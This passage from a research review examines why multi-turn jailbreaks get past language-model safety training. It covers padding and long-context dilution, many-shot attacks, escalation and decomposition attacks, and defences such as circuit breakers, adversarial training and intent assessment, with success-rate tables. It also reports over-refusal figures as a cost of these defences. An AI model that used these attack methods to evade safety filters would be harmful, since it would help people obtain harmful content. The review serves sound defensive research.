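GPT-4.1-nano shows how much lost ability can contribute to apparent safety. Its score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its original level. With *c* estimated from the harmless tasks, the formula gives a similar drop, from 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%, without padding to 0.60 × 0.40, or 24%, with 200,000 tokens of padding. The model's ability halved, while the share of tasks it accepted fell by a little over a third, so lost ability made the larger contribution.

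Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, but its ability had declined further. A model that can no longer follow a long prompt may decline to continue, and a judge that looks only for refusals cannot distinguish that from a refusal on safety grounds.

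With padding of equal length, GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on harmful tasks when the padding was unrelated fiction, followed by relevant articles, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks. Performance also declined more slowly when the padding came before the task, as it would in a conversation. The main results therefore come from an unusually difficult arrangement, with meaningless text between the instructions and the reply. Ordinary conversation of the same length would probably reduce a model's ability less, though its effect on refusals is harder to predict.

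### Relevant documents and longer documents

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used real documents instead of random tokens. Its benchmark has 1,543 cases, each with a harmful instruction and a document on a related subject, averaging 5,424 words. It tested 16 models that were current in 2024, first with the instruction alone and then with the document added. Every model gave a smaller share of safe replies with the document.

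The scoring exaggerates the difference. With a document, Lu and colleagues ran each case twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after, and counted the case as safe only if both replies were safe. The instruction alone had only one chance to fail. If a second try were independent of the first and equally likely to be safe, the rate for two tries would be the square of the rate for one. The table compares this estimate with the measured rates, in per cent:

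| Model | Instruction alone | Estimate for two tries | With document, both replies safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9 | 80.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 54.3 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6 | 30.9 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2 | 55.1 | 13.4 |

The extra chance to fail could explain most of the decline for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, but much less of it for Llama 3.1 8B. The estimate is probably too low, because two replies to the same instruction are likely to be similar. Still, it shows that extra attempts can distort a test of length, as they do comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn attacks.

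To test the effect of content, Lu and colleagues used 400 of the cases and gave four models each instruction with no context, random words, an unrelated document or the original document. The three kinds of context were the same length. All four models were least safe with the original document, while random words and unrelated documents had similar effects. The choice of document made more difference to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini than to the two Llama 3.1 models. Related text had the opposite effect on the classifiers Chen and colleagues tested, slightly improving detection. A document on the same subject may help a classifier recognise a risk but also give a chat model material for a harmful answer.

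They then varied document length in 200 cases where the original document had more than 8,000 words. They split each document into 100-word paragraphs, had GPT-4o mini rate each paragraph's relevance to the harmful subject, and built shorter versions from the highest-rated paragraphs. The Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the documents grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words, but changed little beyond that length.

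For the GPT-4o models, the presence of relevant material evidently mattered much more than its length. Dilution alone would not cause a sharp drop at 500 words followed by almost no decline over thousands more. The Llama result is better evidence for an effect of length, because each extension added paragraphs less relevant than those already there. But it doesn't fully isolate length, since the longer versions also contained more relevant material in total.

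### Meaningless text and many-shot prompts

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, argue that the success of many-shot attacks depends mainly on context length. These attacks are single messages that contain many examples of an assistant answering questions. The examples are normally harmful, and earlier research found that the attacks' effect grows with the number of examples according to a power law. When Kim and colleagues replaced the harmful examples with harmless ones, with essays, or with meaningless text, the attacks often worked at least as well, particularly on Llama models.

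Their own figures give a less simple picture. For Llama 3.1 70B, they report these success rates on 50 harmful requests, in per cent:

| Tokens | With essays | With meaningless text |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 2,048 | 20.7 | 47.3 |
| 4,096 | 86.0 | 48.0 |
| 8,192 | 91.3 | 56.0 |
| 16,384 | 78.7 | 45.3 |
| 32,768 | 46.7 | 28.0 |
| 65,536 | 17.3 | 29.3 |
| 131,072 | 14.7 | 95.3 |

The two columns differ by 81 points at the greatest length, which suggests that length is not the main factor. The success rate with essays also falls steeply beyond 8,192 tokens. Other models follow different patterns. With essays, the success rate against Llama 3.1 8B peaks at 44% at 8,192 tokens, whereas the rate against Qwen2.5-7B stays below 14% until the greatest length, where it jumps to 68%.

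These runs also included a jailbreak instruction at the start of the prompt, so they measure how padding changes the effect of an existing attack and don't show that padding makes a model comply with a plain request. Perhaps a few thousand tokens of ordinary text made the prompt look less suspicious, while much more text also weakened the jailbreak instruction. That would fit the rise and fall with essays, but not the final jump with meaningless text.

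Kim and colleagues ran prompts that combined an ordinary instruction with harmful examples as the added text. Up to about 64,000 tokens, none of the six main models complied with more than 10% of the harmful requests. At about 128,000 tokens, close to the models' limits, the rate rose to 92% for Qwen2.5-7B, 78% for Llama 3.1 70B and 22% for Qwen2.5-14B. It stayed below 5% for the other three.

Neutral text probably would not have much more effect than harmful examples at the shorter lengths, but this is uncertain. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks, and in the runs with a jailbreak instruction, Llama models were often more vulnerable to harmless examples than to harmful ones. The cleanest test would combine neutral text with an ordinary instruction, but Kim and colleagues do not report one.

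### How long is a five-turn attack?

How relevant these experiments are to multi-turn jailbreaks depends on how much text a typical attack contains. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives average lengths for successful attacks on eight models, which range from 1,647 to 5,330 tokens and from 3.4 to 5.0 turns. Dividing tokens by turns for each model gives about 380 to 1,350 tokens a turn, so five turns would contain roughly 2,000 to 7,000 tokens.

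Attacks written by people are about as long. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that a large set of human-written jailbreak conversations averaged 2,732 tokens up to the final request, including the model's replies, with a standard deviation of 729.

The next table sets this range of 2,000 to 7,000 tokens against the lengths at which padding had an effect:

| Test | What happened | Within the length of five turns? |
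|---|---|---|
| Six safety classifiers, chat logs as padding | Detection fell from 69% to 44% by about 2,700 tokens | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B, essays with a jailbreak instruction | Success rose from 3% to 86% by about 4,100 tokens | Yes |
| Llama 3.1, relevant documents | Safety declined steadily with length | Yes |
| GPT-4o, relevant documents | Safety dropped by about 700 tokens, then changed little | Yes, but further length had little effect |
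| Grok 4 Fast, random tokens | Refusals began to fall after 5,000 tokens | Only in longer attacks |
| GPT-4.1-nano, random tokens | Refusals began to rise after 10,000 tokens | No |
| Six Llama and Qwen models, harmful examples with an ordinary instruction | Success stayed at or below 10% up to about 64,000 tokens | No |
| GPT-5, random tokens | Refusals did not fall by 150,000 tokens | No |

A five-turn attack is therefore long enough for dilution to weaken a separate safety filter. If the harm lies in one short passage, a filter that reads the whole transcript could often miss it in an ordinary conversation. This might help attacks succeed against finished products, but it cannot explain the differences that Conley and Chang measured in closed models, because their tests left out such filters.

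The evidence at these lengths is weaker for the chat models themselves. The large effect on Llama 3.1 70B appeared only with a jailbreak instruction, and Lu and colleagues' documents contained relevant material. Both conditions resemble real attacks, in which the conversation usually stays close to the harmful subject. Length may therefore add to the effect of a short attack's content on some older models, but none of these tests shows a few thousand tokens of neutral text overcoming a refusal by itself.

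The contrast is sharpest for GPT-5. In MT-JailBench, attacks limited to ten exchanges succeeded against it up to 25% of the time, even when three judges had to agree. Yet its refusals held up under 150,000 tokens of random padding, at least 20 times the length of a five-turn attack. The two tests used different tasks, and random tokens are a poor substitute for conversation. Even so, the short attacks on GPT-5 probably worked because of what the messages and replies said.

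### Long conversations and agent runs

Length is a more plausible cause when the context reaches tens of thousands of tokens. At 800 tokens a turn, a conversation reaches 50,000 tokens after about 60 turns and 100,000 after 125. The longest role-play dialogues that Luz de Araujo and colleagues generated were in this range. An agent can get there much faster because its tool results also enter the context. Opening ten 25-page documents adds about 100,000 tokens.

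Even at these lengths, padding can raise or lower refusal rates, depending on the model. It made GPT-4.1-nano refuse more and Grok 4 Fast refuse less. A very long context may also leave an agent unable to finish a harmful task it has accepted.

The risk is greatest when a model's refusals weaken before its ability does. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to this in Hadeliya and colleagues' tests. With up to 50,000 tokens of padding, it refused slightly less often and scored higher on harmful tasks, while its performance on harmless tasks held up fairly well. Late refusals also carry risk, because an agent may have gathered information or taken other steps towards the harmful goal before it refuses. When the context was long, Grok 4 Fast in particular made a larger share of its refusals after it had used a tool.

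## Safety training on short exchanges

A few thousand tokens of neutral text rarely overcome a refusal by themselves, but a conversation can differ from a model's safety training in more than length. If that training mostly paired one openly harmful message with one refusal, the model may have learned to refuse such messages but not the same aim when a user pursues it through a conversation. Researchers call a difference between a model's training inputs and its inputs in use a distribution shift.

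Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that training a model to be helpful can conflict with training it to be harmless, and that safety training can miss kinds of input the model can otherwise handle. They called this lack of coverage mismatched generalisation. For example, a capable model can read a request in cipher even if its safety training contained only plain language. *AMT-X* (2026), a paper on testing models with multi-turn attacks, summarises this work and suggests that long adversarial conversations exploit the same gap in coverage.

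Developers teach general abilities using a much wider range of text than they use for refusals, including long documents and ordinary multi-turn chats. A model could therefore be as helpful on the fifth turn as on the first, but less likely to refuse. The circuit breakers fit this pattern, since they stopped most single-turn attacks but failed against multi-turn escalation.

### Tokens, turns and unstated aims

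A conversation can be unfamiliar because it has more tokens, because it has more turns, or because the last message doesn't state the harmful aim. Most real attacks combine these, but each makes its own predictions:

| What is unfamiliar | When refusals should weaken | Training that should help |
|---|---|---|
| More tokens | When neutral text surrounds an openly harmful request, even in a single message | Refusals of requests in long inputs |
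| More turns | When an openly harmful request follows several short, harmless turns | Refusals late in a conversation, including refusals of open requests |
| An unstated aim | When the model has to infer the aim, even from one short message | Refusals of disguised requests, with any number of turns |

The padding experiments mainly tested extra tokens. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, instead emphasise the attacker's unstated aim. Their attack, ActorBreaker, sends up to five messages that look harmless but relate to a harmful subject. They argue that such messages are common in pretraining data but rare in safety data.

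ActorBreaker succeeded 77.7% of the time on average against six models from 2023 and 2024, with three attacks for each goal. Crescendo, which also uses several turns, averaged 49.3%, slightly less than the best single-turn method at 50.8%. Using several turns evidently does not by itself make an attack stronger than a good single-turn one.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, describe mathematically how far a refusal learned from single messages carries over to conversations. Let *Q*(*c*) be the total probability that a model gives to unsafe next tokens after the text *c*. Suppose training reduces this probability by a factor of at least e<sup>Δ</sup> for a single-message request *r*. If a conversation *c* has the same harmful aim, and the unsafe probabilities for *c* and *r* differ by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup> both before and after training, then

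$$Q_{\text{new}}(c) \le e^{\varepsilon} Q_{\text{new}}(r) \le e^{\varepsilon-\Delta} Q_{\text{base}}(r) \le e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta} Q_{\text{base}}(c)$$

where "base" is the model before training and "new" the model after it. With a Δ of 3, training cuts the unsafe probability for the single message to about a twentieth. If ε is 0.5, the probability in the conversation falls to at most e<sup>−2</sup>, or 14%, of what it was. If ε is 1.5 or more, the inequality no longer guarantees any reduction.

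Some conversations will have no matching request in the training data. For a whole conversation of *T* turns, the theorem therefore becomes

$$R_T \le \left[1-\rho\left(1-e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta}\right)\right]B + L$$

*R<sub>T</sub>* is the expected number of unsafe replies, and *B* is the sum of the base model's probabilities of an unsafe reply over the same conversations. ρ is the share of *B* that has a match in the training data, and *L* is any risk that training adds elsewhere. In the example with an ε of 0.5, if ρ is 60% and *L* is zero, the limit is 48% of *B*. Extra tokens, extra turns and an unstated aim could each increase ε, but the theorem doesn't show which matters most.

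### What OpenAI has reported

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

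The weights don't change during a conversation, so only the training's effect on the replies can degrade. OpenAI gave no measurements and did not separate the effect of more tokens from the effect of more turns. It was describing people in distress who talk to ChatGPT for a long time, not attackers who need five messages. The statement is good evidence that safety training can transfer poorly to long conversations, but it doesn't explain why short multi-turn attacks work.

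About a week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an updated model gave 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of OpenAI's desired behaviour across sensitive conversations in general.

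The change most relevant to multi-turn attacks came in May 2026, when OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use earlier signs of risk when interpreting a later request, according to its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). In tests with long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, leaving 70% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe.

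OpenAI attributes these gains to better recognition of how earlier messages change the meaning of later ones. The training therefore seems to have addressed users' unstated aims more than conversation length. OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry relevant warnings from one conversation to another. These help when the signs of risk appear only in earlier conversations.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes agents that work alone for hours or days, for which length matters more. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them to remember instructions kept them aligned for longer. The finding applies to instructions in the transcript, and the post gives no figures for the improvement.

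### How long the training conversations are

Neither the May nor the July post gives the number of turns or tokens in OpenAI's training data. Academic datasets are better documented. In 2025, *MTSA*, by Guo, Li and colleagues, and a paper by Rahman and colleagues both described existing safety work as focused mainly on single exchanges. OpenAI's recent training shows this is no longer entirely true of commercial models.

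The public multi-turn datasets contain fairly short conversations. SafeMTData, released with ActorBreaker, averages 5.08 turns, and XGuard-Train, a later dataset from Rahman and colleagues, averages 5.10. Guo and colleagues stopped their training conversations at five turns. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used conversations of up to seven turns, each limited to about 14,000 tokens. These conversations include refusals at the length of a typical multi-turn attack, but not at the 50,000 or 100,000 tokens that a long role-play or an agent's work can reach.

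### Training on multi-turn attacks

The most direct test of the distribution-shift explanation is to add the missing conversations to the training data. SafeMTData does this using harmful aims from the circuit-breaker training data. According to *X-Boundary* (2025), a paper on another training defence, SafeMTData pairs ActorBreaker's messages with refusals and leaves out aims that overlap with HarmBench. For ordinary fine-tuning, *X-Boundary* follows Ren and colleagues in using twice as much general instruction data as multi-turn safety data, so that the model is also trained to be helpful.

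Rahman and colleagues built XGuard-Train with their own attack, X-Teaming. It contains 30,000 conversations based on 10,000 harmful aims. Where an attack had succeeded, they replaced the harmful reply with a refusal. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on instruction data alone, with SafeMTData added, or with 14,000 of the XGuard-Train conversations added. The attack success rates, in per cent, were as follows:

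| Training data | X-Teaming on Llama | ActorBreaker on Llama | X-Teaming on Qwen | ActorBreaker on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 80.5 | 44.0 | 79.2 | 21.4 |
| With SafeMTData | 49.1 | 8.9 | 77.4 | 8.8 |
| With XGuard-Train | 22.6 | 18.9 | 40.9 | 18.2 |

Each dataset protected best against the attack that produced it. The two datasets have almost the same average number of turns, so if the models had mainly learned to refuse in five-turn conversations, the choice of dataset should have made much less difference. The models seem to have learned a good deal about the content of particular attacks. XGuard-Train has far more conversations, but the size difference cannot explain why SafeMTData gave better protection against ActorBreaker.

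Protection carried over to some unfamiliar attacks. Training on XGuard-Train more than halved ActorBreaker's success rate on Llama, though it barely changed the rate on Qwen. But when X-Teaming could use more attack plans and up to ten turns, it succeeded 52.2% of the time against the Llama model trained on XGuard-Train and 93.7% against the one trained on SafeMTData.

Rahman and colleagues also trained an older Llama model, Llama-3-8B, on SafeMTData and attacked it with X-Teaming, varying the number of turns. The attack succeeded 19.5% of the time with two turns, 92.7% with eight and 87.8% with ten. The model evidently failed to refuse in many conversations longer than the five-turn average in its training data. But extra turns also gave the attacker more chances, and there was no matching test of the model without safety training, so the rise cannot be attributed to unfamiliar length alone.

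Training on XGuard-Train did little to protect against single-message attacks. On one set of disguised harmful requests, the attack success rate against Llama fell only from 25.8% to 23.7%, and on a set of plain ones it rose from 6.7% to 7.5%. The larger gains on multi-turn attacks fit the idea that resisting them requires something single-turn training does not teach. On XSTest, which tests whether a model can tell harmless requests from harmful ones that look similar, the error rate rose from 24.0% to 28.0% for Llama and fell from 34.9% to 27.8% for Qwen.

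### An attacker and a defender trained together

A fixed dataset can only contain the attacks its makers thought of. Guo and colleagues therefore trained an attacking model and a chat model against each other for three rounds, so the chat model saw new attacks as it improved. Each round used 600 harmful aims and 1,000 harmless prompts. They judged a reply partly by how the conversation ended, because an early reply can make a harmful outcome more likely without being harmful itself.

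The training cut the success rate of MTSA's own attacker against Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model from 2023, from 74.5% to 23.5%. It also reduced the success rates of two attacks that were not used in the training. ActorBreaker's rate fell from 43.5% to 12.5%, and that of RedQueen, which hides the harmful aim over several turns, fell from 57.5% to 19.5%.

Harmful replies to single messages also fell, from 24.5% to 11.5% on the BeaverTails test. MTSA may therefore have strengthened refusals in general as well as extending them to later turns. Its training attacks used many disguises, including role-play and splitting an aim into smaller questions, so the model could have learned to recognise hidden intent from either short or long exchanges.

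The method's effect on refusals of harmless requests is unclear. Guo and colleagues write that unnecessary refusals rose by 5.62%, but in their results for Zephyr, the rate on XSTest fell from 28.3% to 23.1%. When Ma and colleagues repeated the method with their own data, the refusal rate for harmless XSTest requests rose from 10.0% to 10.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.2% to 38.4% on Qwen3-8B.

### Recognising intent before replying

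Ma and colleagues compared several training methods on the same multi-turn data, which makes it easier to see what matters besides exposure to conversations. They combined five kinds of attack and matched them with harmless conversations of similar form and length. To do well, a model had to use the content of the messages rather than refuse whenever a conversation had many turns.

In their own method, ShallowDefend, the model writes a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, then its reply. Reinforcement learning rewards the right decision on the last turn. The table gives results for the version that needs no outside judge during training. "All attacks" is the average share of safe replies across five test sets. Three of the sets use attacks absent from the training data, and one of those three contains attacks written by people. All figures are percentages.

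| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: safe replies, all attacks | Llama: safe replies, human-written attacks | Llama: harmless requests refused | Qwen3-8B: safe replies, all attacks | Qwen: safe replies, human-written attacks | Qwen: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 59.9 | 38.0 | 10.0 | 46.1 | 22.3 | 7.2 |
| Fine-tuning on safe replies | 75.9 | 55.1 | 14.0 | 59.9 | 35.6 | 17.6 |
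| MTSA | 69.2 | 47.1 | 10.8 | 84.8 | 70.9 | 38.4 |
| ShallowDefend, instructions only | 66.3 | 44.3 | 8.0 | 71.8 | 46.9 | 14.8 |
| ShallowDefend, after training | 90.4 | 58.5 | 20.4 | 93.4 | 75.2 | 26.4 |

ShallowDefend produced more safe replies than the other methods. On MultiBreak, the collection of scripted attacks from Song and colleagues, it raised safe replies from 59.8% to 96.6% for Llama and from 23.8% to 97.6% for Qwen. However, it also doubled unnecessary refusals on Llama and more than tripled them on Qwen. Human-written attacks still succeeded against Llama about 41% of the time. These attacks were scripts that could not react to the trained model's replies, so an attacker who adapts would probably succeed more often.

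Qwen improved by almost 26 percentage points from the instructions alone, before any training, even though the instructions did nothing to make conversations more familiar. So Qwen evidently already had much of the ability it needed to refuse in a conversation, but did not use it reliably unless it had to state the user's intent and a decision. This was less true of Llama, which gained only about six points from the instructions.

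A further test removed the decision step but kept the assessment, the training data and an outside judge that rewarded safe replies. The resulting Llama model gave fewer safe replies on every test set, and on human-written attacks it did worse than the original model. Training on conversations with the right number of turns was therefore not enough. Removing the assessment instead did much less damage, though it led to more unnecessary refusals.

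Ma and colleagues also wrote the model's decision for it in 104 attack conversations. When they set the decision to "refuse", all the replies were safe, even from models without the new training. These models could still write a refusal late in a conversation, but they had difficulty choosing to refuse. The attacker's unstated aim could cause this difficulty, but so could the model's earlier helpful replies.

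Over-refusal is a common problem in this work. *Not All Turns Matter* observes that multi-turn safety data usually need careful mixing with helpful conversations, and that broad safety responses can make a model less useful. However, training can improve both safety and helpfulness. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) used separate goals for each to train models that read images as well as text. One of them, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, improved by 19% on safety and 32% on helpfulness.

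### Better transfer from single messages

If refusals fail in conversations only because the training examples have too few turns, adding more single-turn examples shouldn't help. Li and colleagues tested this with TRACE, a training method that uses no multi-turn data. It trains on 400 harmful requests, each paired with one safe and one harmful reply.

TRACE compares the model with a copy that has lost its tendency to refuse. It gives a token in the safe reply more weight in training if that token, or the tokens soon after it, are much more likely in the normal model than in the copy. This concentrates training on the part of a reply that leads to a refusal. TRACE also trains the model to avoid selected tokens in the harmful reply and likely alternatives to those tokens.

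For comparison, Li and colleagues trained the same models on the same 400 examples with ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate the safe replies, and with DPO, a standard method that teaches it to prefer the safe reply to the harmful one. The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, of seven multi-turn attacks, five of which could adapt to the trained model's replies.

| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | DPO | TRACE |
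|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 62.3 | 58.7 | 59.0 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9 | 60.3 | 58.9 | 27.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 56.4 | 53.7 | 55.0 | 27.3 |

Ordinary single-turn training hardly changed attack success rates, as the distribution-shift explanation predicts. But TRACE roughly halved them without training the models on any multi-turn conversations, so single-turn examples can teach refusals that carry over, at least in part, to longer exchanges. The protection was uneven, and X-Teaming still succeeded 76.7% of the time against Qwen-3.5-9B.

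TRACE raised the share of harmless requests that Llama refused from 5.5% to 17.2%, but greater general caution, as measured by these refusals, cannot account for most of TRACE's advantage. With a milder setting of TRACE, the model refused 12.2% of harmless requests, and multi-turn attacks still succeeded only 31.3% of the time. With W-DOOR, another training method, it refused 11.8%, but the attacks succeeded 59.3% of the time.

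### A remedy is not a diagnosis

These studies show that training can make multi-turn attacks less successful, but that doesn't establish why the attacks worked in the first place. Even if the original failures came only from repetition, not from unfamiliar conversations, extra safety training that cut an attack's chance of success from 10% to 2% per try would lower its success rate over ten independent tries from about 65% to 18%.

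Training can also correct several problems at once. XGuard-Train contains conversations in which the model cooperates for several turns and then refuses. Training on them exposes a model to longer conversations and more examples of disguised aims, and it also teaches the model that it can refuse after cooperating. Any of these could explain the improvement.

None of the training studies separated the effects of extra tokens, extra turns and unstated aims. Researchers could test these by training three copies of a model on the same number of refusals. One copy would see undisguised requests in long texts, another would see undisguised requests after several short turns, and the third would see disguised requests in single messages. If only the third copy resisted multi-turn attacks, the missing skill would be recognising intent. Existing results somewhat support that conclusion, because training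 on datasets with similar turn counts produced different kinds of protection, and ShallowDefend worked best when the model had to commit to a decision about the user's request.

### An unfamiliar form of input

Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, changed the model's input rather than its safety training. Context compression saves computation by using a separate model, the encoder, to turn text into a smaller set of vectors, which the chat model reads in place of the words. Such systems normally compress a long document and leave the user's question as text, but Nguyen and Lin compressed the whole request.

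They tested two kinds of encoder, ICAE and ARC, on four chat models. Each harmful request was a single message, so there were no earlier turns, and compression made the input shorter. The models refused these shares of 156 harmful requests:

| Chat model and encoder | Refused as text (%) | Refused when compressed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.8 | 10.9 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, ARC | 20.5 | 9.0 |
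| Llama-2-7B, ICAE | 97.4 | 85.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC | 96.2 | 36.5 |

Refusal rates also fell on two standard sets of harmful requests. For example, Llama-3.1-8B refused 84.0% of HarmBench requests given as text and 47.5% when they were compressed.

Nguyen and Lin blame a mismatch in training. The encoders learned to preserve a text well enough to reconstruct it, and nothing in that training rewarded them for preserving the features that trigger a refusal. To look for those features, the researchers trained a probe for each layer of the two models that used ICAE. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal vectors, in this case whether the model is about to refuse. Its learned weights *w* define a direction, and the score

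$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x)$$

measures how far the model's vector *h* for a request *x* points that way. Harmful requests that the models refused as text had positive scores. The scores became negative when the same requests were compressed.

The chat model still had the ability to refuse. When Nguyen and Lin added a refusal signal to the compressed vectors, without retraining the chat model, Mistral-7B v0.2's refusal rate on another standard set of requests rose from 20.4% to 81.2%. It had refused 62.7% of the same requests when they were given as ordinary text.

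The form of the input seems to have been enough to weaken refusals, since length, extra turns and an aim spread over several messages cannot explain this failure. Some of the drop in refusals could still come from meaning lost in compression. The automatic judge only classified each reply as a refusal or not, so an irrelevant answer to a badly compressed request would count as a failure to refuse.

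Compressed vectors are also much less familiar to a chat model than a conversation is. The models in this study learned from text, and their safety training didn't include vectors from these encoders. A five-turn transcript has the same format as the ordinary chats developers use to train models to be helpful. The compression results make it more plausible that a model can understand a request but fail to refuse it because the input is unfamiliar, but they don't show how often this happens in conversations.

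## When harmful intent is spread over several turns

When no single message states the harmful aim, nothing triggers the refusals a model learned from openly harmful requests. The model may therefore comply even if it attends to the whole conversation and was trained on conversations of that length.

Decomposition is the purest case. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define it for a harmful aim *h* and messages *q*<sub>1</sub> to *q<sub>k</sub>*:

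$$\bigcup_i q_i \models h, \qquad q_i \not\models h \ \text{ for every } i$$

An attacker can accomplish a harmful aim through several messages, none of which would be enough alone. In gradual escalation, the last message may reveal more of the aim, but part of its meaning often depends on earlier turns.

A model could fail to detect the harm in a request split over several turns, or it could detect the harm and answer anyway. The reply may be the same in both cases, so researchers have examined models' internal activity and varied how explicit a request's aim is.

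### A defence that acts on the reply

Much of the evidence concerns circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal activity when the model begins a harmful reply. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method.

The training uses two sets of text. One contains harmful replies, and Zou and colleagues found it practical to leave out the requests that produced them. The other contains ordinary conversations and refusals. For a text *x*, let *r*(*x*) be the original model's internal vector and *r*′(*x*) the vector in the model being trained. The quantities to minimise are

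$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(r(x), r'(x))\big) \ \text{ for harmful text}, \qquad \lVert r(x) - r'(x) \rVert \ \text{ for the rest}$$

The loss for harmful text reaches zero when the new vector is at right angles to the old one. The model then can no longer use the internal state that would have continued the reply, and may produce gibberish instead. The loss for other text keeps its vectors close to where they were.

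On Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers cut the average success rate over ten tests from 38.1% to 3.8%. One of the ten used plain requests with no attack, and excluding it raises the 3.8% to 4.1%. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) later reached a 100% success rate by optimising the vectors the model receives in place of words, but a user of a chat service cannot do that.

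*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, by Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft, found that the protection from Zou and colleagues' defence carried over poorly to multi-turn attacks. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations, but a defence that acts on harmful replies should in principle work however the attacker elicits them.

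The 54.2% success rate of automated escalation in the Microsoft study is not directly comparable with the 3.8%, because the harmful aims and judges were different. The multi-turn attacker could also use up to ten turns and take back up to ten messages, so extra attempts probably account for some of the difference. It is fairer to compare the 54.2% with the 64.2% that the same attack achieved on the same model without circuit breakers. Circuit breakers prevented about nine tenths of the successes in the single-turn tests, but only about a sixth of those in the escalation test. Their effect varied widely across the ten aims. With circuit breakers, the success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for one aim but rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for another.

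### The same reply after more turns

To find out why the defence failed, Bullwinkel and colleagues examined how the two Llama models represent a harmful reply. For each model, they trained a probe, here a small neural network, to classify single tokens as harmful or benign. The training data came from 2,400 harmful and 2,400 ordinary single-turn exchanges that Zou and colleagues had used to build the circuit breakers.

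The probes classified 99.7% of the test tokens correctly in the original model and 99.9% in the one with circuit breakers. These figures may overstate the probes' accuracy, because the researchers seem to have split the data by token rather than by exchange. Tokens from one reply could therefore appear in both the training and the test data.

They then carried out five successful escalation attacks by hand and kept the final reply of each one fixed. They fed the model that reply with only the last turn's user message before it, then with the last two turns, and so on up to the full conversation. If *r* is the final reply and *k* the number of turns in the context, the measurement is

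$$S(k) = \frac{\text{tokens of } r \text{ that the probe classifies as harmful, given the last } k \text{ turns}}{\text{tokens in } r}$$

Since the words of the reply never change, any change in *S*(*k*) has to come from the text before them.

*S*(*k*) tended to fall in both models as the context grew. The drop from one turn to two was sharp for all but one of the five attacks. When the context included the whole conversation, the probes classified most of the harmful reply as benign. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose that each message in an escalation lacks an obviously harmful context, so the model's activity stays in a benign region throughout. By the last turn, the model has all the information it needs for the harmful reply but still represents that reply as benign.

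The sudden drop is hard to explain by slow dilution, which would take longer to build up. The drop more closely resembles GPT-4o's abrupt response to relevant documents. However, the Microsoft team did not test neutral turns of the same length, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of length.

### Without turns, or without replies

Bullwinkel and colleagues also changed the conversations in three ways to see which part of the history mattered.

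They put the entire history, including the model's earlier replies, into a single user message. The probe results hardly changed, and the model with circuit breakers still produced the harmful content in four of the five cases. The markers that separate the user's text from the model's therefore made almost no difference. Because the combined version has only one turn, this is evidence against the idea that refusals fail mainly because a conversation has more turns than the training examples did. The turns still matter in practice because attackers use them to get the model to write the earlier replies.

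In another test, they hid those replies from the model while it processed the final one. In some conversations, the probe then classified more of the final reply as harmful, so the earlier replies had helped make it look benign. In others, hiding them had a much smaller effect, and the user's messages seem to have been the main reason the final reply looked benign.

The third change replaced the history with a direct statement of the harmful aim, and the share of tokens classified as harmful rose considerably in every case. The model evidently represents the same harmful text differently depending on whether the request before it states its purpose directly.

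These results come from five conversations, one type of attack and two versions of one model. All five attacks succeeded, so the experiment can't show whether failed attacks look different. The probes were trained only on single-turn examples and, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge, may be responding to some other difference between those examples and the conversations rather than to what the model treats as harmful. The experiment measured the tokens of a reply, which is where circuit breakers act. Whether a model refuses is normally determined before it has written most of its reply, so the results better explain why circuit breakers fail than why the model doesn't refuse.

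### Signs of harm before the reply

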